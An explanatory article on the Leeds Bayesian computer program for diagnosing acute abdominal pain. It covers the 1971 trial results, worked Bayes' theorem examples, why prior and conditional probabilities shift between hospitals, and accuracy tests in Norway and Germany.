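# Performance loss of computer diagnostic aids moved to new hospitals

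## The Leeds abdominal pain program and its results at home

A computer diagnostic aid is a program that takes a patient's symptoms and examination findings, sometimes with test results, and lists possible diseases, each with a probability. Doctors and computer scientists began publishing on the idea in the late 1950s. Over the next twenty years they tried it on mental, hormonal and digestive disorders, among others. Rogers, Ryack and Moeller (1979), reviewing the field from a US Navy laboratory in *Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis*, found 58 studies that had tested a working system. Most of the systems were still experimental, but many diagnosed about as well as an average physician, and a few teams reported 100% accuracy.

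A program of this kind usually gets its numbers from the patients of one hospital, the developing site. A receiving site is a hospital that uses or tests a program from elsewhere, and transfer is the use of a program at a receiving site, whether or not anyone changes its data first. In the 1970s and 1980s, programs that had scored very well at home usually did worse after transfer. How much worse they did, and whether the move itself was the cause, are hard to determine. These questions mattered to the Navy, which wanted an aid for the hospital corpsman who serves as the only medically trained person aboard a submarine. The Navy could not expect to collect several hundred cases of appendicitis on a submarine, so any program the corpsman used would have to come from elsewhere.

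The best-documented case is a program for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. A University of Leeds group led by the surgeon F. T. de Dombal built it and first tested it in 1971 at the city's General Infirmary. The program picked the right diagnosis in 91.8% of 304 patients, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

### Why the acute abdomen

Surgeons use the term "acute abdomen" for sudden abdominal pain that brings someone into hospital as an emergency. The Leeds team included pain that had begun within a week of admission. They chose this problem because it was common and had few causes. A single surgical unit took in 304 eligible patients in eleven months, and seven diagnostic categories covered 97% of them: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), obstruction of the small bowel, pancreatitis, perforated peptic ulcer, diverticular disease (trouble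 in small pouches of the bowel wall) and non-specific abdominal pain (pain for which doctors find no cause needing surgery). Doctors reach the diagnosis mostly from the patient's story and a physical examination, so the program could do without lengthy laboratory tests. When surgeons open the abdomen, they can usually see what was wrong, so evaluators can check the program's diagnosis against what the surgeons found.

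That last advantage is weaker for the largest group, the 149 of 304 patients whose final diagnosis was non-specific pain. Most of them never had an operation. Their pain settled, they went home, and the team reviewed them later. The label also covered a few people with conditions such as urinary infection that did not need a surgeon. So for about half the series, the diagnosis treated as correct largely meant that no more serious condition had been found.

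Abdominal pain was also hard enough to diagnose that doctors could use help. The diagnosis on admission agreed with the final one in only 44.8% of the patients. Of all 858 opinions that doctors gave on the ward, 563 (65.6%) proved correct. An expert who wrote a leading textbook on the subject put his own accuracy at around 70%. A wrong diagnosis can lead a surgeon to wait on an inflamed appendix, which may then burst, or to perform a negative laparotomy, in which he opens the abdomen of a patient with non-specific pain and finds nothing that called for emergency surgery.

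### From the form to the probabilities

A doctor questioned and examined each patient and filled in a structured form, a printed sheet listing the findings to ask about and record. Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, a 1999 commentary, notes that the team had first removed items that clinicians interpreted too differently. A research assistant then entered the data, because the computers of the time were awkward to use. Horrocks, McCann and colleagues (1972), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis*, described using an English Electric KDF9 computer with a terminal in a busy clinical department. By then they had put 2,034 cases through it.

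The program produced a printout in plain English with a probability for each disease. The team wanted doctors to need no knowledge of computing except that the machine could be wrong. They compared it to a stethoscope, which a doctor may consult and then overrule.

Between the form and the printout lies a calculation with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It was the usual choice, and Rogers and colleagues found it in 60% of the studies they reviewed. The calculation needs two kinds of number. The prior probability of a disease, P(D), is how common the disease is among the patients who reach the program, before anyone considers their findings. The conditional probability, P(S | D), is how often doctors record the finding S in patients who have disease D. Out of these comes the posterior probability, P(D | S), which is the figure on the printout:

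P(D | S) = P(S | D) × P(D) ÷ P(S)

The divisor, P(S), is the frequency of the finding among all patients. The program calculates it by adding up P(S | D) × P(D) for the seven diseases, so the posteriors always sum to 100%.

The theorem is hard to apply to a real patient, who has many findings. Twenty yes-or-no findings can combine in more than a million ways, and no hospital will ever see enough patients with pancreatitis to learn how often each combination occurs in that disease. Programs like the one in Leeds therefore use the independence assumption, which treats the findings as unrelated to one another within each disease. The probability of the whole set is then the product of the separate probabilities. A few hundred patients are enough to estimate these, and the Leeds team had records of 600.

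Suppose, for example, that a patient can have only appendicitis or non-specific pain. The 1971 trial found these in the proportion of 85 to 149, which gives priors of 36% and 64%. Suppose also, using invented conditional probabilities, that doctors record tenderness low on the right side in 60% of patients with appendicitis and 20% of those with non-specific pain. For a patient with this tenderness, the product of the prior and the conditional probability is 0.36 × 0.60 = 0.216 for appendicitis and 0.64 × 0.20 = 0.128 for non-specific pain. The posterior for appendicitis is then 0.216 ÷ (0.216 + 0.128), or 63%. If the patient also has guarding (a tightening of the muscles over the sore place), and guarding has the same two frequencies, the products fall to 0.130 and 0.026 and the posterior for appendicitis rises to 84%.

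That second step is valid only if tenderness and guarding are unrelated among patients with the same disease. If everyone who has one also has the other, guarding adds no information and the correct answer is still 63%. Signs of inflammation tend to occur together, so the assumption is generally false, and multiplying related findings as if they were independent pushes the posteriors towards 0 or 100%. According to Rogers and colleagues, Norusis and Jacquez argued in 1975 that even small dependencies between symptoms raise the error rate substantially above the lowest achievable one.

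The program still did very well in Leeds. One reason may be that this fault can distort a probability without changing the order of the diseases. In the example, appendicitis is first on the list whether its probability is 63% or 84%, so a trial that scores only the first diagnosis will count both as correct.

### The trial of 1971

The trial ran from 1 January to 1 December 1971 in the professorial surgical unit of the Infirmary. For each patient, the team recorded the diagnoses of the house surgeon (the most junior doctor), the registrar (a more experienced doctor, still below consultant rank) and anyone more senior who saw the patient. They entered the registrar's initial findings into the program. The team kept the program's result from the ward doctors so that it could not influence the treatment or the final diagnosis it had to match.

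The team took the disease with the highest posterior probability as the program's diagnosis. Their main measure was overall accuracy, the share of patients whose predicted diagnosis matched the final one. The results by disease were as follows.

| Final diagnosis | Patients | Program correct | Most senior clinician correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-specific abdominal pain | 149 | 136 | 117 |
| Appendicitis | 85 | 84 | 75 |
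| Cholecystitis | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| Small-bowel obstruction | 17 | 16 | 17 |
| Pancreatitis | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Perforated peptic ulcer | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Diverticular disease | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Other | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| All patients | 304 | 279 (91.8%) | 242 (79.6%) |

Registrars scored 77.0%. House surgeons scored 72.2% in the 266 patients for whom they left a diagnosis.

The comparison with the registrars is a cleaner test of the program than the main comparison, which is with the senior clinicians. The program worked from the registrar's own findings, taken at the same moment, so the gap of almost fifteen points reflects how each used the same information. The senior doctor often arrived some hours later, when the signs had changed and the diagnosis was clearer. The team knew that this put the program at a disadvantage but kept the comparison because hospitals actually work that way.

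The team also counted ten unusual cases among the program's 25 failures. In two, the doctors could not agree on the findings, so nobody could enter any data, and in the other eight, the patient's disease was not on the program's list. Excluding these ten raises the accuracy rate to 94.9%. The team reported that figure but called it unrealistic, because no ward can count on admitting only patients with listed diseases.

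Overall accuracy is still a crude measure. Diagnosing every patient in this series with non-specific pain would have been 49% accurate. Overall accuracy also counts a missed appendicitis and a needless operation equally, though surgeons and patients would not. Sensitivity and specificity separate these errors. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease in whom the program or doctor correctly identifies it. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease in whom they correctly rule it out.

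For appendicitis, the program's sensitivity was 99% (84 of 85 cases), against 88% for the senior clinicians. The program also raised fewer false alarms, although higher sensitivity often brings more. Of the 149 patients with non-specific pain, the program diagnosed appendicitis in 6 and the senior clinicians in 27. Within that group, specificity for appendicitis was about 96% for the program and 82% for the clinicians.

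Most of the program's advantage came from telling these two conditions apart. It was right in 37 more patients than the senior clinicians were, and non-specific pain and appendicitis account for 28 of the 37. There were very few cases of the rarer diseases, so differences there prove very little. For example, the program found all four cases of diverticular disease and the clinicians found two.

The team also calculated that if the surgeons had followed the program's output in those two groups, they would have performed six negative laparotomies, and no patient with appendicitis would have waited for surgery. The surgeons actually performed twenty-odd negative laparotomies, and six patients with appendicitis were under observation for more than eight hours before anyone decided to operate. The calculation is hypothetical because nobody acted on the program's output, and it does not show whether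 doctors who could see the output would follow it at the right moments.

### The longer series

In 1974 de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported on 552 patients. The program's accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 81.2% for the senior clinicians. The program had been almost equally accurate among the 304 patients, which is reassuring because a result due to luck in that smaller series would probably not have held in a larger one.

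More surprisingly, the doctors' own diagnoses improved markedly during the trial. The proportion of inflamed appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, and the rate of negative laparotomy dropped sharply. After the trial ended in August 1972, both rates drifted back towards their old levels.

There was no control group, so this pattern could have other explanations. But if the unit had simply been getting better at surgery, or had hired better staff, performance should not have drifted back after the trial. De Dombal and colleagues suggested that, besides the program's advice, the gains came from constant feedback on how doctors' diagnoses had turned out and from the discipline of setting out findings for a computer. Hasman similarly notes that the structured form seemed to improve doctors' performance, probably because they recorded more of the relevant findings when they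 had it in front of them.

The program's diagnostic accuracy is a separate question from whether doctors do better work with the forms, feedback and computer together. Doctors could improve at a new hospital even if the program diagnosed inaccurately there, so a trial that finds such improvement does not show that the program's probabilities were still right at that hospital.

### Doctors' estimates in place of patient data

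Collecting the records of 600 patients is slow, and several researchers at the time thought it unnecessary. They suggested asking doctors who had seen many cases of appendicitis how often it comes with vomiting, for example, and putting their answers into the program. If this had worked, nobody would have needed a large survey to build such a program, and a new hospital could have had its own version after some interviews.

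*Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues, 1972) tested the idea on 472 patients with acute abdominal pain. The program assessed every patient twice, once using the data from the 600 real patients and once using probabilities that a group of six clinicians had estimated. Rogers and colleagues report that it scored 91.1% with the patient data and 82.2% with the estimates, a difference of about 42 patients.

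The design was good because both runs used the same patients and the same method of calculation, so only the numbers supplied to the program can explain the nine-point drop. The Leeds group concluded that large surveys of real patients were still necessary. The 82.2% is about what senior clinicians scored in the 552-patient series, but the two figures come from different sets of patients and the similarity may be a coincidence. It does not show that a program using doctors' impressions would diagnose like a doctor.

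Other teams' results were mixed. A 1974 study by Birk and colleagues agreed with Leeds on a wider range of diseases, with accuracy of 84% using medical records and under 70% using estimates. But Gustafson and colleagues had reported in 1971 that subjective probabilities performed as well as counted ones and took less time and money to get. The Leeds panel had only six clinicians, and a different six, or more careful questioning, might have narrowed the gap. The experiment does show that a program can lose nine points of accuracy because its probabilities are off, even when its method, list of diseases and patients stay the same.

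Rogers and colleagues reached a related view in their review of other studies. Researchers who ran several statistical methods on the same data mostly found small differences, and two of the comparisons cited in the review showed gaps of one and four percentage points. Results varied much more when the same method was used on different data. Accuracy with Bayes' theorem ranged from 57%, for asthma and related lung diseases, to 100%. The reviewers attributed most of this spread to the diseases, since some are easier to tell apart than others. They also mention a comparison of ten methods on one data set in which accuracy varied by 13 points, more than the Leeds program lost with its estimates. The choice of method therefore mattered, but a program keeps the same method when it moves to a new hospital, while its probabilities describe particular patients examined by particular doctors.

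### What the home trials leave open

The 1971 trial was careful by the standards of its field. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, later criticized studies of the acute abdomen for poor design, bias, selective reporting and statistical naivety, but some of these criticisms apply less to this trial than to others. The team tried to include every eligible patient, settled the program's answer before the final diagnosis was known, and counted unlisted diseases as errors. The trial's main limitation is that it tested the program on new patients only in the place where its developers worked.

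The developers ran both the 1971 trial and the longer series in their own unit. They had designed the form, defined its terms and built the database, and they were available to explain anything unclear. The program therefore had expert attention that another hospital could not count on, though this does not imply that anyone bent the results. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, found that such tools performed better when their own developers evaluated them than when independent investigators did. This association does not show whether developers scored their tools favourably or simply used them more competently, but either would make a tool's results at home a poor guide to the results other users will get.

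The findings, moreover, came from registrars, who had examined many more abdomens than doctors in their first year of practice. This matters because a program that multiplies conditional probabilities can only be as good as the findings entered into it. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) studied more junior doctors at eight British centres and gave this difference in experience as the reason their results differed from those of the original work. The 1971 trial offers no way to check this explanation, because the team never ran the program on the house surgeons' findings for the same patients, which would have taken little extra work.

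The trial also excluded patients who could give no medical history and patients who never received a definite diagnosis. This hardly affected the score in Leeds. The team mentions a two-week-old baby, an unconscious patient, and a patient whose appendicitis was still in doubt after the operation. Counting all three as failures would have made the accuracy 90.9%. The exclusions could matter more in a hospital that admits many people too ill or confused to answer questions. A program that depends on the patient's history is of little use for these people, and the Leeds figure does not apply to them.

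The trial also left out the many patients whom staff in the Infirmary's receiving room sent home without the surgical unit seeing them. The proportions in the table, including 28% appendicitis and 49% non-specific pain, therefore describe only the patients whom the Leeds receiving room admitted in 1971. A hospital that sent fewer people home, or used the program in the receiving room itself, would give it a different mix of patients.

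## Why a program's probabilities stop fitting in a new hospital

The Leeds program's prior and conditional probabilities came from counts of patients whom Leeds doctors had examined. If another hospital runs the program with these numbers unchanged, the Bayes' theorem calculation is still valid, but the results are right only if a count at the new hospital would have given similar numbers.

Probabilities estimated in Leeds may not fit a new hospital, for three reasons. The new hospital may see the diseases in different proportions, which changes the prior probabilities. Its patients may have the same diseases at an earlier or milder stage, and so actually have fewer of the typical findings. Or its doctors may use a word on the form differently, and so record a finding more or less often in patients just like those in Leeds. *Factors influencing the transferability of medical decision support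 systems* (Nolan, Brender and McNair, 1991) draws a similar distinction between epidemiology and terminology, and lists both, along with methodology, as the most important medical factors in whether a system can move.

### Who reaches the program

A disease's prior probability in a hospital depends partly on how many local people get it and partly on who refers and admits patients. Hasman gives referral policy as one reason the quality of the Leeds program's advice varied between places. Appendicitis will be common on the ward if family doctors send in only patients they strongly suspect of having it, but rare if anyone with a stomach ache can walk in.

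The share of patients with appendicitis ranged from 6% to 33% in the evaluations of the Leeds program that Liu and colleagues collected. It was 82% among the Philadelphia patients, all already in hospital, whose data Alvarado used to build an eight-item checklist for the disease.

The mix of patients can also differ between two departments of one hospital. In *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department*, Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) tested a Bayesian program at the General Infirmary at Leeds itself, in the department where patients first arrive. Of 1,537 patients who came with abdominal pain over 13 months, the team excluded 341, mostly because the pain had lasted more than a week or was incidental to another condition. Among the remaining 1,196, the computer correctly diagnosed 69.9% of those with surgical disorders.

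That is far below the 91.8% from the same hospital's surgical ward, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The ward figure covers every patient in its series, including the large group with non-specific pain, and registrars recorded the ward's findings. Patients in the emergency department may also have been at an earlier stage of their illness. So the 22-point gap cannot be used to measure the effect of a changed prior. It does show that a program's score at its home hospital may hold for only one department.

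Wilson's team also gave the department's doctors regular feedback on their own results and the computer's. During the study, the proportion of patients they sent home without ill effects rose from 20% to 39%. If a department's doctors send home twice as many people, the mix of patients reaching the surgical ward changes, and priors counted there beforehand are out of date. A hospital's priors can therefore change even when the program stays in the same hospital, and the program may contribute to the change.

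### The same disease with different findings

Conditional probabilities look more stable but can also differ between hospitals, because the signs of a disease change as it develops. Someone with appendicitis who arrives two hours after the pain began may not yet have the signs that another patient shows after two days, so a hospital that sees people early will record those signs less often in the same disease.

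In a Finnish study, the conditional probabilities had probably changed while the priors were about the same. *Presentation and diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in Finland* (Ikonen, Rokkanen and colleagues, 1983) compared 326 patients at a hospital in Tampere with patients in England and Norway and with an international series of 6,097. The diseases occurred in very similar proportions. A computer then diagnosed the Finnish patients using the British and worldwide data. For appendicitis, cholecystitis and non-specific pain, it did roughly as well as the doctors who saw them. For obstruction of the small bowel, it was right in only 22% of cases, while the doctors were right in 73%. In the 1971 trial, the Leeds program had found 16 of 17 such obstructions.

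Ikonen and colleagues concluded that small-bowel obstruction presents unusually in Scandinavia. Their series probably included few cases of obstruction, about 18 if it was as common in Tampere as in Leeds, but a fall to 22% is hard to attribute to chance. The doctors recognized most of the obstructions, so it was possible to diagnose these patients, though the doctors may have had information that the computer lacked.

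### The same word for different findings

Another possible explanation for the Finnish result is that the doctors in Tampere recorded something differently. Hasman reports that doctors at different sites interpreted the program's terms differently. He warns that this changes the conditional probabilities and can make the program dangerous to use.

One doctor, for example, may record guarding whenever a patient flinches, and another only when the muscles stay tight throughout the examination. If the stricter doctor's hospital supplied the data, guarding will be rare in those data among patients with harmless pain, and the program will treat a flinch recorded by the looser doctor as strong evidence of appendicitis. A surgeon who followed the program might then operate unnecessarily. If the looser doctor's hospital supplied the data, the program will count the stricter doctor's "no guarding"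 too heavily against appendicitis, and a patient who needs an operation may wait. The Leeds team had dropped items on which clinicians disagreed too much, but such a check covers only the doctors who take part in it.

The recorded frequency of a finding in a disease can differ between hospitals because the patients differ or because the doctors do, and the two causes need different remedies. If doctors use a word differently, training may bring them into line with the program's data. If the patients differ, the hospital needs new data, because training will make the record of findings more accurate but the program's data still won't fit it. The surest way to tell the two causes apart would be to have doctors from both hospitals examine the same patients.

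Without such a test, the pattern of errors provides some evidence. Careless or unusual recording should cause errors in diagnosing several diseases at once, and in Tampere the errors were confined to one, which favours Ikonen and colleagues' interpretation. But some items on the form, such as bowel sounds, matter more for obstruction than for appendicitis, and a local habit in recording just those items could also have produced the result.

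### A worked example

The size of these effects is easiest to see with one finding and two possible diagnoses, appendicitis and everything else. Liu and colleagues tabulate two real series that can supply the priors. In the Leeds series of 1971, 85 of 302 patients had appendicitis, or 28%. (The trial had 304 patients; the missing two are probably those for whom nobody could enter any data.) In a London series published in 1992, 130 of 1,985 had it, or 6.5%.

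Suppose doctors record a certain finding in 80% of patients with appendicitis and 10% of the others (both figures are invented). In Leeds, they would record it in 68 of the 85 patients with appendicitis and about 22 of the other 217. Of the 90 or so patients with the finding, 76% have appendicitis, so the program would print a posterior probability of 76%.

In London, with the same two frequencies, the finding would turn up in 104 of the 130 patients with appendicitis and about 186 of the other 1,855, so only 36% of the patients with the finding would have the disease. The finding is as closely tied to appendicitis as before, but there are so many more patients without appendicitis that false alarms outnumber true ones.

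The conditional probabilities may also change. If London doctors recorded the finding more loosely, so that it appeared in 20% of the other patients, there would be 371 false alarms and the correct posterior would fall to 22%. If instead London patients came in earlier and only half of those with appendicitis had the finding, the correct posterior would be 26%.

| Hospital and assumption | With the finding: appendicitis | With the finding: everything else | Correct posterior | Posterior from Leeds figures |
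|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 68 of 85 | 22 of 217 | 76% | 76% |
| London, prior changed only | 104 of 130 | 186 of 1,855 | 36% | 76% |
| London, looser recording as well | 104 of 130 | 371 of 1,855 | 22% | 76% |
| London, earlier disease instead | 65 of 130 | 186 of 1,855 | 26% | 76% |

The last column never changes because a program that keeps the Leeds figures does the same calculation for every patient with the finding. The example illustrates only this mechanism. The real program weighed many findings against seven diseases, so the example doesn't show what it printed for any patient in London.

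Loosening the definition would probably also pick up a few more patients with appendicitis, but this makes little difference. If the finding rose from 80% to 90% among patients with appendicitis, the posterior would be 24% instead of 22%. When a disease is uncommon, the frequency of a finding among everyone else matters much more. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* gives a similar hypothetical example about fever in children with abdominal pain, of whom 11% have appendicitis. If 56% of the children with appendicitis have a fever, and 13% of the others, a child with a fever has a 36% chance of appendicitis. Raising the first figure by 15 points lifts that chance to 41%, and so does lowering the second by only 3 points. Doctors who apply a term slightly more loosely to patients with nothing much wrong can therefore distort the posterior more than a considerable change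 in the disease itself would.

### When admission depends on the findings

One can correct a wrong prior by counting how often each disease occurs at the new hospital and entering the new proportions. This needs only a list of final diagnoses, whereas new conditional probabilities need detailed records of several hundred patients. It works if each disease looks the same in both places and only the proportions differ. In the example, entering the London prior changes the probability from 76% to the correct 36%.

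In 1976 the statistician Dawid argued that the conditional probabilities often change between hospitals along with the priors. Nobody knows a patient's disease before admission, so hospitals admit patients largely because of their symptoms, and this selection affects both kinds of probability.

Suppose 1,000 people arrive in a receiving room and 100 of them have appendicitis. The finding is present in 80 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900, so someone with the finding has an 80 in 170 chance of appendicitis, or 47%. The receiving doctor admits everyone with the finding and half of those without it, which sends the ward 90 patients with appendicitis and 495 without. The prior probability of appendicitis has risen from 10% to 15%, and the finding is now present in 89% of the patients with appendicitis (up from 80%) and 18% of the others (up from 10%). Every number in the program has changed,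 but a patient with the finding still has a 47% chance of appendicitis, because the doctor admitted all 170 people who had it.

A program built in the receiving room would thus give the right answer on the ward without any changes. If a doctor entered the ward's prior of 15% but kept the old conditional probabilities, the program would print 59%, which is off by 12 points.

Dawid concluded that researchers should study the probability of a disease given the symptoms, rather than concentrate on how often a symptom occurs in a disease. He recommended a form of logistic model, which estimates this probability directly. The advantage depends on what he called reasonable conditions. In the example, it holds because the doctor chose patients only by a finding that the program also uses. If the doctor had chosen them by how ill they looked, and the form had no box for that, the 47% would have changed.

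The probability of disease given the findings also changes if the disease itself becomes more or less common, for instance because a neighbouring hospital starts taking all the children. The probabilities of the findings given the disease may then stay the same, and Dawid showed that in many situations the change in the probability of disease takes a simple form that can be allowed for. Which of a program's numbers remain usable therefore depends on why the mix of patients changed. Either less appendicitis in London or a more generous admissions policy there could explain the difference between the counts of 85 in 302 and 130 in 1,985.

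### What each change does to a program's scores

Evaluators measured these programs in several ways, and a change that ruins one measure can leave another untouched. The effects are easier to follow in terms of odds. If a disease has a probability of 75%, the odds are 3 to 1. For two diagnoses, Bayes' theorem then becomes:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the patient's findings occur in people with the disease than in people without it. For the finding in the worked example, it is 80% ÷ 10%, or 8.

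A wrong prior multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor. The Leeds prior odds of appendicitis, 85 to 217, are about 5.6 times the London ones, so a program with the Leeds prior would overstate every London patient's odds by that factor. The program would be poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities would not match observed frequencies. Of the patients given a 76% probability of appendicitis, only 36% would have it. The order of the patients would stay the same, however, because everyone's odds are multiplied by the same number, so a surgeon who could see only ten patients would be right to see the same ten.

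Statisticians measure this ranking with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is 1.0 if the program separates the sick from the healthy perfectly, and 0.5 if it does no better than chance. A changed prior alters neither the curve nor the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in those without it. For the invented finding, this ratio is 36 in both cities. Looser recording cuts it to 16 and earlier disease to 9, and both also worsen the ranking.

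The choice among several diseases is more sensitive to changes in the priors, because each disease's probability depends on its prior relative to the others. The invented patient with tenderness low on the right side had a 63% chance of appendicitis when the priors came from the 1971 trial. In a hospital with one case of appendicitis to every ten of non-specific pain, the correct figure is 23% and non-specific pain should come first, but a program with the Leeds priors would still name appendicitis.

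A change in overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose the program in the worked example diagnoses appendicitis whenever the posterior is above 50%, which with the Leeds prior means whenever the finding is present. It would be right in 87% of the Leeds patients. In London, where only the prior differs, it would be right in 89%, even though most of its diagnoses of appendicitis would now be wrong. Entering the correct London prior would raise its accuracy to 93%, because no patient's posterior would reach 50% and the program would never diagnose appendicitis.

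Sensitivity is therefore a better guide to what has gone wrong. An unaltered program gives the same output for the same findings in any hospital, so the share of appendicitis cases it detects depends only on the findings recorded on those patients' forms. If that share falls after a transfer by more than chance would explain, a changed prior cannot be the whole cause.

Specificity and the ranking are slightly less secure evidence, because the "everything else" group is a mixture of conditions. If a finding occurs in 5% of patients with non-specific pain and 20% of those with other conditions, its frequency in the whole group depends on the proportions of the two. In practice, a low prior also usually comes with other differences. Liu and colleagues point out that a tool's sensitivity and specificity are known to vary with how common the disease is, and that places where it is common may have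 different kinds of patient from places where it is rare. A hospital that admits patients more freely will probably have a smaller proportion with appendicitis and see them at an earlier stage of the disease.

### How much error a Bayesian program can stand

In theory, these problems may not matter much. Ben-Bassat, Klove and Weil (1980), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Classification Models*, concluded that Bayesian classifiers tolerate large errors in their probabilities. They considered two classes, such as appendicitis and everything else, with prior and conditional probabilities that were wrong by some factor, and derived formulas for K, the ratio of the computed posterior to the correct one.

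A simple version of K shows why. If the program overstates the odds by a factor r and prints a posterior of q, then ordinary algebra gives:

K = q + r × (1 − q)

For the patient in London with one finding, r is 5.6 and q is 0.76, so K is 2.1 and the printed figure is about twice what it should be. As q approaches 1, K also approaches 1, whatever r is, so a wrong prior makes little difference when the evidence for the disease is overwhelming. When the evidence points strongly away from the disease, K is large but the probabilities are tiny. A chance of one in a thousand, overstated fivefold, is still only about half of one per cent.

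The table below extends the worked example to patients with two or three findings. The findings all have the same invented frequencies and are independent of one another.

| Findings present | Program with Leeds figures | Correct in London, prior changed only | Correct in London, looser recording of each finding too |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 76% | 36% | 22% |
| Two | 96% | 82% | 53% |
| Three | 99.5% | 97% | 82% |

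With three findings, the wrong prior changes the probability by about two points, and it is hard to imagine a surgeon acting differently at 97% than at 99.5%. Even with two findings, the program names the right diagnosis. This tolerance of a wrong prior may partly explain why *Transferability of Medical Decision Support Systems Based on Bayesian Classification* (Zagoria and Reggia, 1983) reported "surprisingly accurate" results from diagnosing local stroke patients with probabilities from a distant database.

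The last column is more worrying because a wrong prior enters the calculation only once, while a wrong conditional probability enters with every finding it affects. If doctors are looser with all three findings, the error in the program's odds doubles three times, and r rises from 5.6 to about 45. Errors from small samples might point in different directions and partly cancel, but if a hospital's doctors generally examine less strictly, the errors would mostly point the same way.

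The table also makes the program look better than it is by treating the findings as independent. Signs in real patients overlap, so the diagnosis is certain in fewer patients than the table suggests.

The 1980 result therefore holds best when there are two diagnoses, the findings are decisive, the errors do not mostly go in the same direction, and the user wants only the more likely diagnosis. The Leeds program chose among seven diseases, and its accuracy fell by nine points when clinicians' estimates replaced its counted probabilities for the same patients. Its users also saw the probabilities. A surgeon deciding whether to operate or wait may well treat 76% and 36% differently, and most wants advice about patients whose findings are inconclusive.

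## Accuracy tests of the Leeds program by outside investigators

Bayes' theorem explains how a program's probabilities can be wrong in a new hospital, but measuring how much accuracy the program loses there requires testing it on that hospital's patients. Groups in several countries tested the Leeds program this way, entering their own patients' findings and comparing the program's diagnosis with the final one.

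Most of the available figures come from tables by Liu and colleagues, who classified the diagnoses in each study only as appendicitis or not appendicitis. This makes the studies easier to compare, but it also makes the program look more accurate. A diagnosis of pancreatitis in a patient with an inflamed gallbladder counts as correct, because neither disease is appendicitis. On this measure, the program had a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 96% in the 1971 Leeds trial, compared with 88% and 86% for the senior clinicians.

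### Copenhagen

In one of the first tests abroad, a Danish team used the Leeds system with patients in Copenhagen and published a report in 1976. Bjerregaard, Brynitz and colleagues published *Evaluation of use of the computer in the differential diagnosis of patients*, on the same subject, in a Danish medical journal in 1978.

It is unclear how accurate the program was in Copenhagen, who entered the findings, or whether the program used probabilities from Leeds or from Danish patients. Liu and colleagues list neither report, even among the studies they excluded, so their tables do not provide these details.

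Without those details, the Copenhagen test cannot show whether the program stays accurate in a new hospital. The most important detail is whether the probabilities came from Leeds or Denmark. A poor score with Leeds probabilities would suggest that they did not fit Danish patients, while a good score with Danish ones would show only that the method works when a hospital supplies its own data. Bjerregaard later worked on how to measure whether a program's stated probabilities are reliable.

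### A small county hospital in Norway

Kirkeby's 1987 test took place in the surgical department of a small county hospital in Norway. The investigators enrolled patients in order of admission, which guards against picking easy cases. But they had only 77 patients, 18 of whom had appendicitis.

The program identified 13 of the 18 patients with appendicitis and correctly ruled it out in 31 of the other 59 patients. The hospital's own doctors, working without the program, identified 14 and correctly ruled it out in 23. Because there were so few patients, the true rates could be quite different. The table gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

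| Result in Norway, 1987 | Patients | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, sensitivity | 13 of 18 | 72.2% | 49% to 88% |
| Doctors, sensitivity | 14 of 18 | 77.8% | 55% to 91% |
| Program, specificity | 31 of 59 | 52.5% | 40% to 65% |
| Doctors, specificity | 23 of 59 | 39.0% | 28% to 52% |

Even so, the program almost certainly did worse in Norway than in Leeds. Its specificity was over 40 percentage points lower. The sensitivity estimate is based on far fewer patients, but the program detected 84 of 85 appendicitis cases in Leeds and only 13 of 18 in Norway. If it had been equally sensitive in both places, a difference this large would occur by chance only about once in 2,000 trials.

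Whether the program did better or worse than the Norwegian doctors is much less certain. Their sensitivity differed by one patient and their specificity by eight. The difference of eight could be luck, depending on how often the program and the doctors disagreed, which cannot be worked out from the totals. If they disagreed about only eight of the 59 patients and the program was right every time, luck is an unlikely explanation. If they disagreed about twenty and the program was right about fourteen, chance would produce a gap of eight or more in roughly one study in nine.

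Neither the program nor the doctors diagnosed appendicitis accurately. The program diagnosed it in 41 patients, of whom 13 had it, and the doctors diagnosed it in 50, of whom 14 had it. Ruling out appendicitis in all 77 patients would have been correct for 59 of them, compared with 44 for the program and 37 for the doctors, but it would have missed all 18 patients who had the disease.

The doctors' specificity is the most puzzling figure, because it was less than half that of the senior clinicians in Leeds. The patients may have been harder to diagnose. If family doctors sent in mainly people who seemed to have appendicitis, even those without it would have looked as if they had it. The doctors may also have written down appendicitis as a precaution when they only wanted to observe the patient. Or the standard for the final diagnosis may have differed from the one in Leeds. Liu and colleagues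 had to assume that Kirkeby used the Leeds criteria.

The program's specificity fell by 43 points between Leeds and Norway, and the doctors' fell by 47. Both may have fallen because the Norwegian patients were harder to diagnose, in which case much of the program's loss may have had nothing to do with its probabilities. But poor examinations could also have lowered both, because the program and the doctors' own diagnoses both depend on what the doctors find when they examine patients.

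### Six surgical departments in Germany

Kraemer's 1993 study was large enough to remove most of the statistical doubt. It covered 1,254 consecutive patients in six German surgical departments, of whom 210 (17%) had appendicitis. The program identified 111 of those 210, a sensitivity of 53%, and correctly ruled out appendicitis in 938 of 1,043 others, a specificity of 90%. The confidence interval for the sensitivity is 46% to 60%, and even the upper end is far below the result in Leeds.

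The program diagnosed appendicitis in 216 patients, close to the actual total of 210, but about half of those diagnoses were wrong. It missed 99 cases and raised 105 false alarms. It classified 1,049 patients correctly, only six more than if it had ruled out appendicitis in everyone.

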